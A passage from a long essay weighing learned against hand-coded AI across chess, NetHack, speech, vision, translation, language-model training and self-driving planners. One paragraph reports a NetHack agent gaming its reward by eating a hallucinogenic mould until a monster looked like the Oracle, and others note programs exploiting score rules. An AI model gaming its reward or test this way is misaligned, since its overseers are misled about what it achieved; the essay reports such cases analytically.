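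Stockfish's early networks learned from millions of positions that the program had searched and scored with the hand-written formula they later replaced. Later networks learned from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The networks in Stockfish 18, released in 2026, trained on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated.

People still write Stockfish's search by hand and still find improvements to it. On the best hardware, it now covers over 500 million positions a second. Leela stays closer to AlphaZero, but it lost to Stockfish in most of the tournament finals that the Stockfish team listed for version 16. The best chess program is therefore a hybrid, and Clune's sequence from hand-coded to fully learned systems has stopped in chess with the search still to be learned. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network that reached grandmaster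 level in fast online games without any search, but it learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

### NetHack and the 2021 challenge

In NetHack the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and carries it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time and contains hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. Death is permanent. A winning game can take more than 100,000 steps, and most serious players rely on guides by other players.

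Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) designed a contest to compare the two approaches directly, which they describe in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*. Teams could train a program or write one by hand, and there were separate prizes for the best entry with a neural network and the best without. Each program had the full set of 113 keyboard actions and had to play every type of character, from the strong Valkyrie to the weak Tourist. The organisers ranked the finalists by games won and then by median score, over 4,096 games per submission. No program won a game, so the median score decided the contest.

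Hand-coded programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, RAPH. Even RAPH was a hybrid, in which hand-written rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and a neural network controlled only the fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) reports a more than fourfold gap between the two approaches, possibly because it leaves out hybrids. The neural teams also had a head start, since the organisers gave only them working programs to build on.

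AutoAscend consists of strategies that can interrupt each other. Exploring gives way to fighting when a monster appears, and fighting gives way to emergency healing. Its rules for food show how much its authors knew about the game:

- Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
- If there are none and the character is hungry, eat stored rations.
- If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

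A learning agent would have to discover the prayer rule by accident, when it was about to starve, and then connect its survival to one keypress among thousands. Hambro and colleagues give similar reasons for the gap. Programmers could write a plan such as "Find Minetown" directly, while learning to form plans at several levels was an unsolved problem. There was no obvious way to give a learning agent the contents of the players' guides. Learning agents were also bad at working out which early action had caused a much later result.

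The contest's score was an imperfect measure of how well a program played. It rewards killing weak monsters near the entrance, so some programs stayed on the first level by design, and some ended games early once they had enough points. AutoAscend was also only the best of a group of poor players. Its median score is only just above what the NetHack community considers a beginner's score, while the average winning human game scores about seven million.

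### Learned agents on NetHack since 2021

*NetHack is Hard to Hack* describes an attempt to close the gap by training networks to copy AutoAscend. The researchers recorded its play, including which strategy it was using at each moment. Larger networks and more data were not enough to match AutoAscend.

Reinforcement learning has improved steadily at NetHack with more practice. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 40 billion steps. They discarded the game's score and rewarded agents mainly for revealing new parts of the map. They also wrote four other rewards, for returning to earlier levels, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. One part of the agent chooses the current weight of each reward, and another acts to maximise the weighted combination. The agent regularly reached landmarks on levels 5 to 9 and had begun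 to find a side branch entered by a staircase going up. This is the best result for reinforcement learning, but these levels are still early in the game.

Matthews and colleagues state that only humans have beaten NetHack. But NetHackWiki's *Bot* records that a hand-coded program based on one called BotHack won on a public server in January 2015. *LuckyMera* (2023) attributes BotHack's success mostly to a loophole that no longer exists.

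The usual test for language models is *BALROG* (2024), a set of six game environments of which NetHack is the hardest. It scores a NetHack game by the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level the agent reaches, based on how often human players who got that far went on to win. The models of 2024 were very far from solving the game. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best game on the public leaderboard is now 20.6%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The paper's own agents keep a complete log of their play and write small programs to search it. The best of these agents reached 25.7% in its first game, and 40.8% when it could play the same dungeon five times and consult its log of earlier deaths. Average results were lower. GPT-5.6's best of five attempts averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

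These percentages aren't comparable with AutoAscend's 5,300 points, so it is unclear whether language models have overtaken the best hand-coded program. Language models still benefit from hand-written code. For *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 skills for NetHack, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range, and let 14 language models call them instead of pressing individual keys. Average progress rose from 0.69% to 1.98%, and the cost per game fell by 86%. GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84% of games with the skills and 3% without them. The skills also made learning faster. The best small model that the researchers trained to use them scored about 1,000 points, far short of AutoAscend, though the rules of the two tests differ.

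Language models can now write such code. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game and an empty file, and had them develop a program that plays the game without further help from a language model. One of the test games was a small, unpublished dungeon game that the agents could not have read about. Programs by GPT-6 Astra cleared it in 97.9% of trials, and other programs beat the hardest built-in opponent in the strategy game StarCraft II. Huang and Xiao did not test NetHack. If a coding agent wrote a winning NetHack program, the program would consist of explicit rules like AutoAscend's, but the result would count in favor of machine learning in the extrapolation argument, because a learned system rather than a person would have written the rules.

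### Hanson's list of simplifying assumptions

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson contrasts two reactions to AlphaGo. Newcomers conclude that a machine that can play Go this well will soon be able to do anything, as people in the 1960s expected of a machine that could play chess. Researchers with long experience admire the result, then list the simplifying assumptions that made the problem easier. Hanson doesn't provide the list, but it is easy to write one for Go and check whether the same assumptions hold in NetHack.

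| Simplifying assumption | Go | NetHack |
|---|---|---|
| The player can see everything relevant | Yes | No, most of the dungeon is hidden |
| Chance plays no part | Yes | No |
| The program can test moves on an exact copy of the game before playing | Yes | No, it can only practise in other games |
| Even a beginner's games end in a clear win or loss | Yes | No, a win is clear but beginners never reach one |
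| There is always an equally strong opponent to practise against | Yes, a copy of itself | No |
| There are few kinds of object and action | Yes | No |
| Games are short | Yes, a few hundred moves | No, often tens of thousands |
| Practice games are cheap and unlimited | Yes | Yes |

Machine learning won at chess and Go, where nearly all the assumptions hold, and lost at NetHack, where nearly all of them fail. This supports the list of assumptions less than it appears to, because anyone writing the list today already knows these results, so the list needs to be tested on other games.

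Chess has the same answers as Go in every row, yet programs with hand-written evaluations dominated it for two decades after Deep Blue. Deep Blue depended on two of the listed properties, full visibility and an exact copy of the game, which help hand-coded search as much as they help learning. So we can use the list to identify games that a method like AlphaZero's should eventually win, but not to predict when.

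In StarCraft II, much of the map is hidden, there are very many possible actions, and a game lasts thousands of steps. DeepMind's AlphaStar still reached the top human league in 2019, using a network that learned from human games and then from playing against versions of itself. As in Go, every game has a winner, and a program can practise against its equals. These two features seem to matter more than the others in the table.

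In NetHack, wins are too rare to learn from, so researchers have to reward something else, and agents learn to collect that reward instead of winning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster keep changing its appearance. When a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success.

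The list also omits the hand-coders' main advantage in 2021, which was that people had already written guides to the game. Learning agents could not use those guides then, but today's language models have been trained on a great deal of text about NetHack. They should now play well if knowledge had been the only obstacle. Logs and ready-made skills help them, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in applying that knowledge over thousands of steps. Some of the difficulty comes from the test itself. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* found that the standard software hides much of the game from agents and restricts what they can do.

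Go counts as an easily scored task in the extrapolation argument, so on the illustrative figures used earlier, a win there multiplies the odds that learning is the route to general AI by only 1.3. The loss at NetHack should divide those odds by a number closer to 1, rather than by the 3 those figures give, because an early loss is fairly likely even on a task that learning will eventually win. At chess, for example, learning was behind in 1997 and ahead twenty years later. The divisor would rise again if learned agents stayed behind at NetHack for many more years with plenty of compute.

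## Speech, vision and language

The claim that machine learning succeeds on a wide range of tasks rests largely on speech recognition, image recognition and translation. In all three, machine learning took over from hand-written knowledge. The early systems each did one job, but a single large language model now does many, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. This matters more to the extrapolation argument than another benchmark win would.

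### Speech recognition

From 1971 to 1976, the American defence research agency now called DARPA paid several teams to build programs that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Most relied on hand-written knowledge of sounds, grammar and meaning. The best, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, understood 95% of its test sentences. A rival, HWIM, understood 44%, though it allowed a much wider choice of words at each point. Sutton counts this contest as a win for statistical methods, but people had written Harpy's grammar and pronunciations. Harpy's main advantage was combining them into one network of permitted sentences that it could search quickly.

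Learned methods became dominant in speech recognition in the 1980s with the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a hidden series of states, each roughly a piece of a speech sound. Given a recording *A*, the program looks for the word sequence *W* that maximises P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*). The first factor is how likely people are to say those words, estimated by counting word sequences in text. The second is how likely those words are to produce that sound, estimated from transcribed recordings. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost the same, so the program has to use the first factor to choose between them. In 1988 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx used this method to get 96% of words right on a task with a 997-word vocabulary, even with speakers who weren't in its training data.

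In 2011 researchers at Microsoft replaced the part of a speech recognizer that matches sounds to states with a deep neural network and kept the rest. On recorded telephone conversations, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2017 Microsoft had reached 5.1%, about the same as professional transcribers.

Speech recognition was more successful for some speakers than for others. In 2020, Stanford researchers tested five companies' systems on recorded interviews and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

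### Image recognition

In the ImageNet contest, each program learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) reports that a deep network called AlexNet got 15.3% wrong in 2012, more than ten percentage points better than earlier models. Its closest rival that year got 26.2% wrong, slightly worse than the winner of 2011. By 2015 the best networks got 3.6% wrong.

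AlexNet competed against the hybrids in Clune's sequence, which already learned how to combine hand-designed features. The contest therefore compared a fully learned system with partly learned ones, although people often cite it as a win for learning over hand-coding.

In 2019 researchers at Berkeley tested whether the improvements were real by collecting new photographs in the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones. The original scores were therefore too high, but the ranking of methods was sound, and the single-task claim depends on the ranking.

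### Machine translation

The first public demonstration of machine translation, in 1954, used 250 words and six rules. Rule-based systems later grew much larger. In the early 1990s, IBM's Candide challenged the leading one, Systran. IBM's team had worked on speech recognition and reused the formula from that work. To translate a French sentence, Candide looked for the English sentence that was most probable in itself and most likely to have produced the French. It learned both probabilities from text, including the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament.

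In a 1993 DARPA evaluation, the statistical translation system Candide scored higher than the rule-based Systran for fluency (0.58 against 0.54) but lower for preserving meaning (0.67 against 0.74). Rule-based translation was still competitive, and Google used Systran for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system.

Neural networks then overtook the statistical systems within about three years. The usual measure is BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. On one English-to-German test, the best statistical system of 2014 scored 20.7. The transformer scored 28.4 in 2017, more than 2 points above the best earlier result of any kind.

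Translation is hard to score because a sentence has many good translations and the BLEU metric penalises some of them. Machine learning still outperformed other approaches because people had already produced millions of translated sentences it could learn from. Having many examples can therefore make up for the lack of a reliable score.

### Twenty years of vision papers

*Learning the Bitter Lesson* tests whether computer vision as a whole followed Sutton's advice. The researchers sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, the field's main conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models scored each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, including how far the work favored learning over engineering and whether it would improve with more compute.

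Marks for learning and for using compute rose throughout, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but marks for search did not. Papers closer to Sutton's principles tended to attract more citations, but the relationship was weak. The total mark explained 17% of the variation in citations among papers from 2015, the highest share for any year, and almost none among those from 2021.

The study shows that vision researchers came to work as Sutton recommends. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, since citations measure what other researchers find interesting, which depends on fashion as well as results. The scoring was also loose. No human expert checked it, and the instructions counted gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, as a kind of search. In a sample run, the abstract of the original transformer paper received 8 out of 10 for search, although the paper's idea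 was not about search.

A vision researcher at Brown University accepts the bitter lesson for vision in *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), but points out that robot hands are still as clumsy as an infant monkey's. The researcher argues that ordinary video lacks the information about contact and touch that a robot needs. If that is correct, more compute will not be enough without different data.

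### How a large language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages:

1. **Prepare the text.** They collect trillions of words and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. **Train the network to predict.** A transformer reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was 0.5, the penalty is 1, and if it was 0.9, the penalty is about 0.15. Gradient descent changes each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and the process repeats across the whole collection.
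3. **Show it good answers.** The network trains on examples of instructions and suitable responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions.
4. **Train it on preferences.** People compare pairs of answers. A second network learns to give each answer a rating *r*, so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))), which is the Elo formula on a different scale. The language model then trains to produce answers with high ratings.
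5. **Let it practise.** The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects where a program can check the result. Training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.
6. **Connect it to tools.** Ordinary software lets the model run programs or search the web and gives it the results, which turns it into an agent.

In step 2 nobody tells the model which tasks it is learning. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was trained on very little French, yet it scored 11.5 BLEU when translating French into English. GPT-3, released a year later, was about a hundred times larger and was trained on far more text. It scored 39.2 when its prompt included a few examples. Neither model was trained separately to translate. By 2024 general language models were among the best systems in most language pairs at the main annual translation contest, ahead of many built only to translate.

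A language model can attempt tasks its developers never considered, which answers an objection a sceptic could have made to deep learning in 2012. The objection was that deep learning, like expert systems in the 1980s, was a general method whose individual products were narrow. AlexNet could not translate, for example, and a new task required new data and a new training run.

Step 4 also weakens the objection that learning beats other techniques only where answers are easy to score. Nobody can write a program by hand to score a letter of condolence, so developers trained a network to predict how people would score it. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes harder as the work becomes more specialised.

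### What a common factor would show

Epoch AI's correlations and Krakauer's factor analysis both show that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index builds on this. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The index can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Because the formula assumes a single capability, the index doesn't prove that there is one, but a good fit between the formula and the scores is evidence for it.

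A single factor for general capability fits models' benchmark scores well, but not perfectly. After Epoch AI accounted for this factor, the next largest difference was between models good at agent tasks and models good at mathematics and vision. A separate analysis of 591 language models on 12 tests also found one general factor, on which larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns.

Training offers a simple explanation. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says improving the prediction stage makes every later step easier, because the model starts out more capable and makes fewer mistakes as it practises. A common factor like this supports the most-tasks claim, since one improvement helps in many places.

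A correlation between language models' abilities does not show that the models have something like human general intelligence. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed are correlated because all three increase with age. Similarly, newer models have more compute and better data than older ones, and this alone could make unrelated abilities improve together. Comparing models of the same age and size would be more informative, just as psychologists compare children of the same age.

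A factor analysis also can't measure abilities that the tests leave out. Even a task that is included adds little if every model scores close to zero on it, as the models of 2024 did at NetHack, because the scores barely vary. A single factor could explain nearly all the differences between models on forty benchmarks even if every model almost entirely lacked some necessary ability. Models with high scores can also give disappointing results in ordinary work.

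### How independent are the wins?

Deep learning's successes in speech, vision and translation came within about five years of each other, and all three depended on graphics processors becoming cheap enough for training networks. They also involved some of the same people. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto was central to both speech and vision, and Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's authors, went on to build one of the first successful neural translation systems. The earlier successes of statistical methods in speech and translation also had a team in common, at IBM.

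With the illustrative figures for easily scored tasks, the three wins would multiply the odds that learning is the route to general AI by about 2.1 if they were independent, and by 1.3 if any one of them guaranteed the other two. The true figure is somewhere in between. Sound, photographs and sentences are very different kinds of data, so a method that worked on one could easily have failed on the others.

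One language model's successes in law, medicine and programming are even less independent of each other, and are mainly evidence that different kinds of intellectual work have something in common.

### Is predicting text enough?

AI's leading figures disagree about what this success means. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted at Davos in January that AI would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, while sceptics there argued for a completely different approach.

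Sutton complained to Patel in 2025 that language models build in human knowledge and also that they have no real goal. He argued that a model trained to predict what a person would write isn't shown what happens next in the world, so it has nothing to correct itself against. This is a fair description of step 2, but in step 5 the model tries something and is updated according to whether it worked. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* names coding, cybersecurity and mathematics as the subjects AI is best at, and this kind of practice is easiest to arrange in them. Sutton can therefore credit some of AI's success in these subjects to learning from experience.

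The rest of his complaint still applies. A model's connections normally stay fixed after release, however much it is used, which is why the NetHack agents needed a written log of their earlier deaths. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, makes a similar point in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). Seven years ago he would probably have called today's models general AI, but he thinks they still cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

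Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a news agency in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). One of his arguments is that longer answers are more likely to go wrong. If each token has a chance *e* of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 tokens, that is about 1 in 23,000.

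The calculation assumes that no mistake can be repaired. Current models often detect an error, go back and try another approach, and they produce very long proofs that a computer can check line by line. The argument would still apply to mistakes that a model cannot detect.

LeCun's second argument is that most of what a young child learns is not in any text. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as a large language model is trained on. He wants systems built around a world model, a network that predicts what would follow from a possible action in the present situation. It predicts the important features and leaves out details such as the movement of every leaf. The system can then search for a series of actions that leads to its goal.

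This argument has held up better, since robots remain far behind programs that work with text. Nobody knows how much it matters for intellectual work. Language models do well on many questions about the physical world that LeCun's argument suggests they couldn't answer, but researchers have mostly tested them on situations that can be described in words.

LeCun's proposed systems would also use deep networks that learn from data. If he is right, developers will have to change the architecture and the training data, but the broader conclusion that general AI will come from machine learning will still hold.

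Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that extrapolating from language models could give good forecasts even if those models never reach general AI. When an old approach has stopped improving with scale, a new one has usually taken over and progress has continued. This is a reasonable argument about when general AI might arrive, but it doesn't identify which technique will lead there, since the forecast would come true whichever approach took over.

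### Are people a sensible yardstick?

LeCun is also an author of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which rejects general AI as a goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue that people only seem general because they can't see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program. People adapt very well, but mainly to tasks that evolution prepared them for.

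Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

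Both sides can be right, because they use "general" differently. The extrapolation argument depends only on a list of the intellectual work people do, not on whether people are general in either sense. A system that can do nearly all of that work would be just as important if the list turned out to be narrow.

Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because no learning algorithm is best at every problem and a system that spreads its resources over many tasks has less for each. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new, a concern they share with François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles.

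Evidence is mixed on whether specialized systems outperform general ones. In chess, the specialized engine Stockfish is far stronger than any language model. In translation, general models have caught up with specialized ones, apparently because knowledge of the world helps with choosing the right word. The "no free lunch" theorem, that no algorithm is always best, gives little reason to favor specialized systems on real tasks. It averages over every possible problem, and most of those have no pattern. Real tasks have a lot in common, and a general system can learn the common part once.

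### The work people still do

Herbert Roitblat thinks people deserve most of the credit for what language models achieve. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the number of layers, the choice of problems and the wording of the prompt. He lists only one contribution from the machine, adjusting parameters.

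Roitblat illustrates the problem with a study in which a language model diagnosed patients better than physicians did, including physicians who could use the same model. The researchers spent a long time perfecting the model's instructions, while the physicians wrote theirs in minutes. He concludes that the study measured the quality of the instructions.

Comparing the lengths of the two lists exaggerates the human share. The single entry on the machine's list covers hundreds of billions of learned numbers, which store nearly all of the model's knowledge. Most of the 17 human contributions are made once and used for every task, whereas the people who maintained XCON had to write new rules for each new product.

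More fundamentally, Roitblat argues that people turn a messy problem into a tidy one before a machine starts work on it. A tidy problem has a clear goal, a known set of moves and a way to test a solution. Chess is tidy, but deciding what to do about climate change is not. He doubts that current models can supply the missing structure. His example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement, but a person may notice that the task is impossible because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners were the same colour.

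Models can repeat that solution because people have published it, but Roitblat expected them to fail on problems of this kind with no known answer. In September 2026, however, OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The agents could not have copied the answer from the web. Roitblat's claim about structure has held up better, since mathematicians had chosen that problem and stated it exactly long before any AI system worked on it.

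Roitblat also warns that it is a logical fallacy to infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. A model may pass a test with a general method or with a trick that works only on that test. Passing therefore doesn't prove that the method is general, but it can still be evidence. A trick is less likely than a general method to work on new and varied problems, so each success on such a problem makes it less likely that the model is using a trick.

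### What researchers expect

The most quoted survey on current methods is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the survey had 475 participants and that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. More than 60% also saw a need for symbolic methods, which Gary Marcus has long wanted to combine with neural networks.

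The 76% figure may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) notes that only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body. "Current approaches" is also vague. Someone who expects general AI to come from a new kind of neural network could have agreed with the majority, so the survey is evidence against the narrow conclusion but provides little evidence about the wide one. The survey also predates most of the progress from step 5.

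Newer surveys have not repeated the question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* found that 46% of respondents expect only a few organisations to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expect dozens. The Council thinks this reflects a split over whether more data and compute will keep producing better models, but it did not ask that directly.

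The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when general AI would arrive, not how. It counted a system as general AI only if it outperformed 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median expert's midpoint estimate for its arrival was 2050.

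Experts have no track record of predicting general AI, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of work, the date was 2116.

One of their forecasts can already be checked. In 2025 the Institute's panel gave a median estimate of 60% for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The most confident quarter gave at least 81% and the least confident quarter at most 30%. Forecasters with low figures often argued that language models were fundamentally incapable of it.

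Suppose one forecaster gave an 81% chance that the problems would be solved within 15 years, another gave 30%, and each expected the same chance of success in every year that the problems remained unsolved. The first would then have given about a 10.5% chance of success in the first year, and the second about 2.4%. The early solution was therefore about 4.5 times as probable on the first forecast as on the second. This is substantial evidence for current methods, but only for problems that someone has already stated precisely.

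## Self-driving cars

Few industrial problems have attracted as much money and data as driving. Unlike in the games and benchmarks, the hardest situations are rare and a mistake can kill someone. Hand-written rules lasted longer in driving than in image recognition or translation, and in 2023 a simple hand-written planner still beat learned planners on the main planning benchmark. Learned planners have since overtaken it. Even Hanson, who had doubts about AI in industry, suggested in 2016 that self-driving might be an exception.

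### The parts of a driving system

Engineers usually divide the job into four parts:

- **Perception** turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds.
- **Prediction** forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds.
- **Planning** chooses a path and a speed.
- **Control** works out the steering, acceleration and braking needed to follow the plan.

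If a cyclist approaches a parked van, for example, perception detects both, prediction forecasts that the cyclist will swing out, planning sets a lower speed, and control applies the brakes.

Developers adopted machine learning for these parts at different times. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to steer a van from camera images, but it could do little more than follow a road. The teams that did best in DARPA's driverless races of 2005 and 2007 wrote their planners by hand. After 2012, developers switched to deep networks for perception, and later for prediction. They kept writing planners by hand for longer, partly because they wanted to be able to trace the reason for each decision. Control still relies heavily on conventional formulas, since the physics of a car is well understood.

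### The planning contest of 2023

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared hand-written and learned planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In each 15-second test, the planner gets a detailed map and the recorded position and speed of every other road user, so it doesn't have to handle perception errors.

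nuPlan scores planners in two ways. The open-loop test replays a recording and measures how closely the planner's planned path over the next eight seconds matches what the human driver did. The planner controls the car only in the closed-loop test, where its mistakes affect what happens next. The other cars in that test either repeat their recorded movements or, in the reactive version, adjust their speed to the traffic ahead of them. The closed-loop score, out of 100, covers progress, comfort, speeding and near misses, and a planner that causes a collision with another vehicle gets zero for that run.

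Most learned planners of the time were trained to predict what a human driver would do next. If one steers ten centimetres too far to the right, the car is now somewhere the human driver rarely was, so the next prediction is slightly worse, and the errors can build up until the car leaves the road. Errors can't build up this way in an open-loop test, because the replay puts the car back on the human's path at every step.

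The simplest hand-written planner in the comparison used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the car in front:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the car in front, *s*\* the desired gap and *δ* a constant. For example, if *a* is 1 m/s², *v*₀ is 15 m/s and *δ* is 4, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 0.8 m/s² on an empty road. It slows at 0.2 m/s² if the gap ahead equals *s*\*, and at 3.2 m/s² if the gap is half of *s*\*.

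Dauner and colleagues built a better planner, PDM-Closed, around this formula:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line.
2. It assumes that everyone else will keep moving at their present speed and in their present direction.
3. It uses the IDM formula to draw up 15 plans, combining five target speeds with three positions: on the centre line, and a metre to either side.
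4. It simulates each plan for four seconds and scores it for safety, progress and comfort.
5. It follows the best plan, or brakes hard if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

The results on 1,118 test scenarios, known as Val14, were lopsided:

| Planner | Type | Closed-loop score (reactive) | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 83 |
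| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 86 |
| IDM | Hand-written | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 | 42 |

A formula more than twenty years old drove better than every learned planner. Open-loop scores, which measure how closely a planner matches human paths, were also a misleading guide to progress in driving. The planner that scored best on them, PDM-Open, used only the centre line of its route and the car's own motion, and had no information about other road users.

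The researchers also won the 2023 nuPlan contest, against 24 other teams, with a hybrid. The contest averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores, so they added a learned component to PDM-Closed that corrected only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller doesn't use that part, so the component raised the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. When a similar component corrected the whole path, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

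PDM-Closed had advantages that a real car would not have. Its formula for choosing between plans closely resembled the benchmark's scoring, and it relied on an accurate map and accurate perception. It also never changed lanes. Learned planners did lose the contest, but the result counts mainly against learning by imitation.

### Learning to drive by practice

The next learned planners learned by practice instead of by copying human drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained at Apple entirely in a simulator called Gigaflow. Copies of the network control all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated town, up to 150 at a time. Each copy earns rewards for reaching its destination and loses them for collisions, running red lights and jerky driving. The researchers varied the weights on these rewards,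 so some copies drove cautiously and others ran red lights, and the network had to learn to deal with both. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine.

The network scored 93.8 on nuPlan's reactive test without having seen any human driving. It had 15 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers judged that none was its fault. In nine of them, another vehicle had appeared inside the car's own outline because of errors in the data. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 from reinforcement learning with about a thousandth as much practice.

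The Apple network averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in its own simulator, while American drivers average about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes. The comparison favors the network because every other road user was a copy of it, set to drive safely. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they worked only in simulation and largely left out perception.

A network that practises only against copies of itself, and is rewarded just for arriving safely, may also learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road if its copies all do the same. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) penalised a network for straying too far from the habits in a small sample of human driving. In tests among replayed human traffic, the network caused collisions 2.1% of the time when trained without human data and 0.7%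 when trained with a 30-minute sample. A network trained only to imitate 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of tests.

Learned and hybrid planners led on nuPlan in 2026. InterPlan is a harder test that adds roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and other rare situations to nuPlan scenes. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh et al., 2026) describes the first fully learned planner to lead on both tests. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner et al., 2026) combines PDM-Closed with a partly learned planner. Each proposes a path at every step, and hand-written code chooses between them.

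| Planner | Type | nuPlan (reactive) | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM, 60 plans per step | Hand-written | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| Gigaflow | Learned by practice | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |
| TerraZero | Learned by practice | 94.2 | 70.9 |

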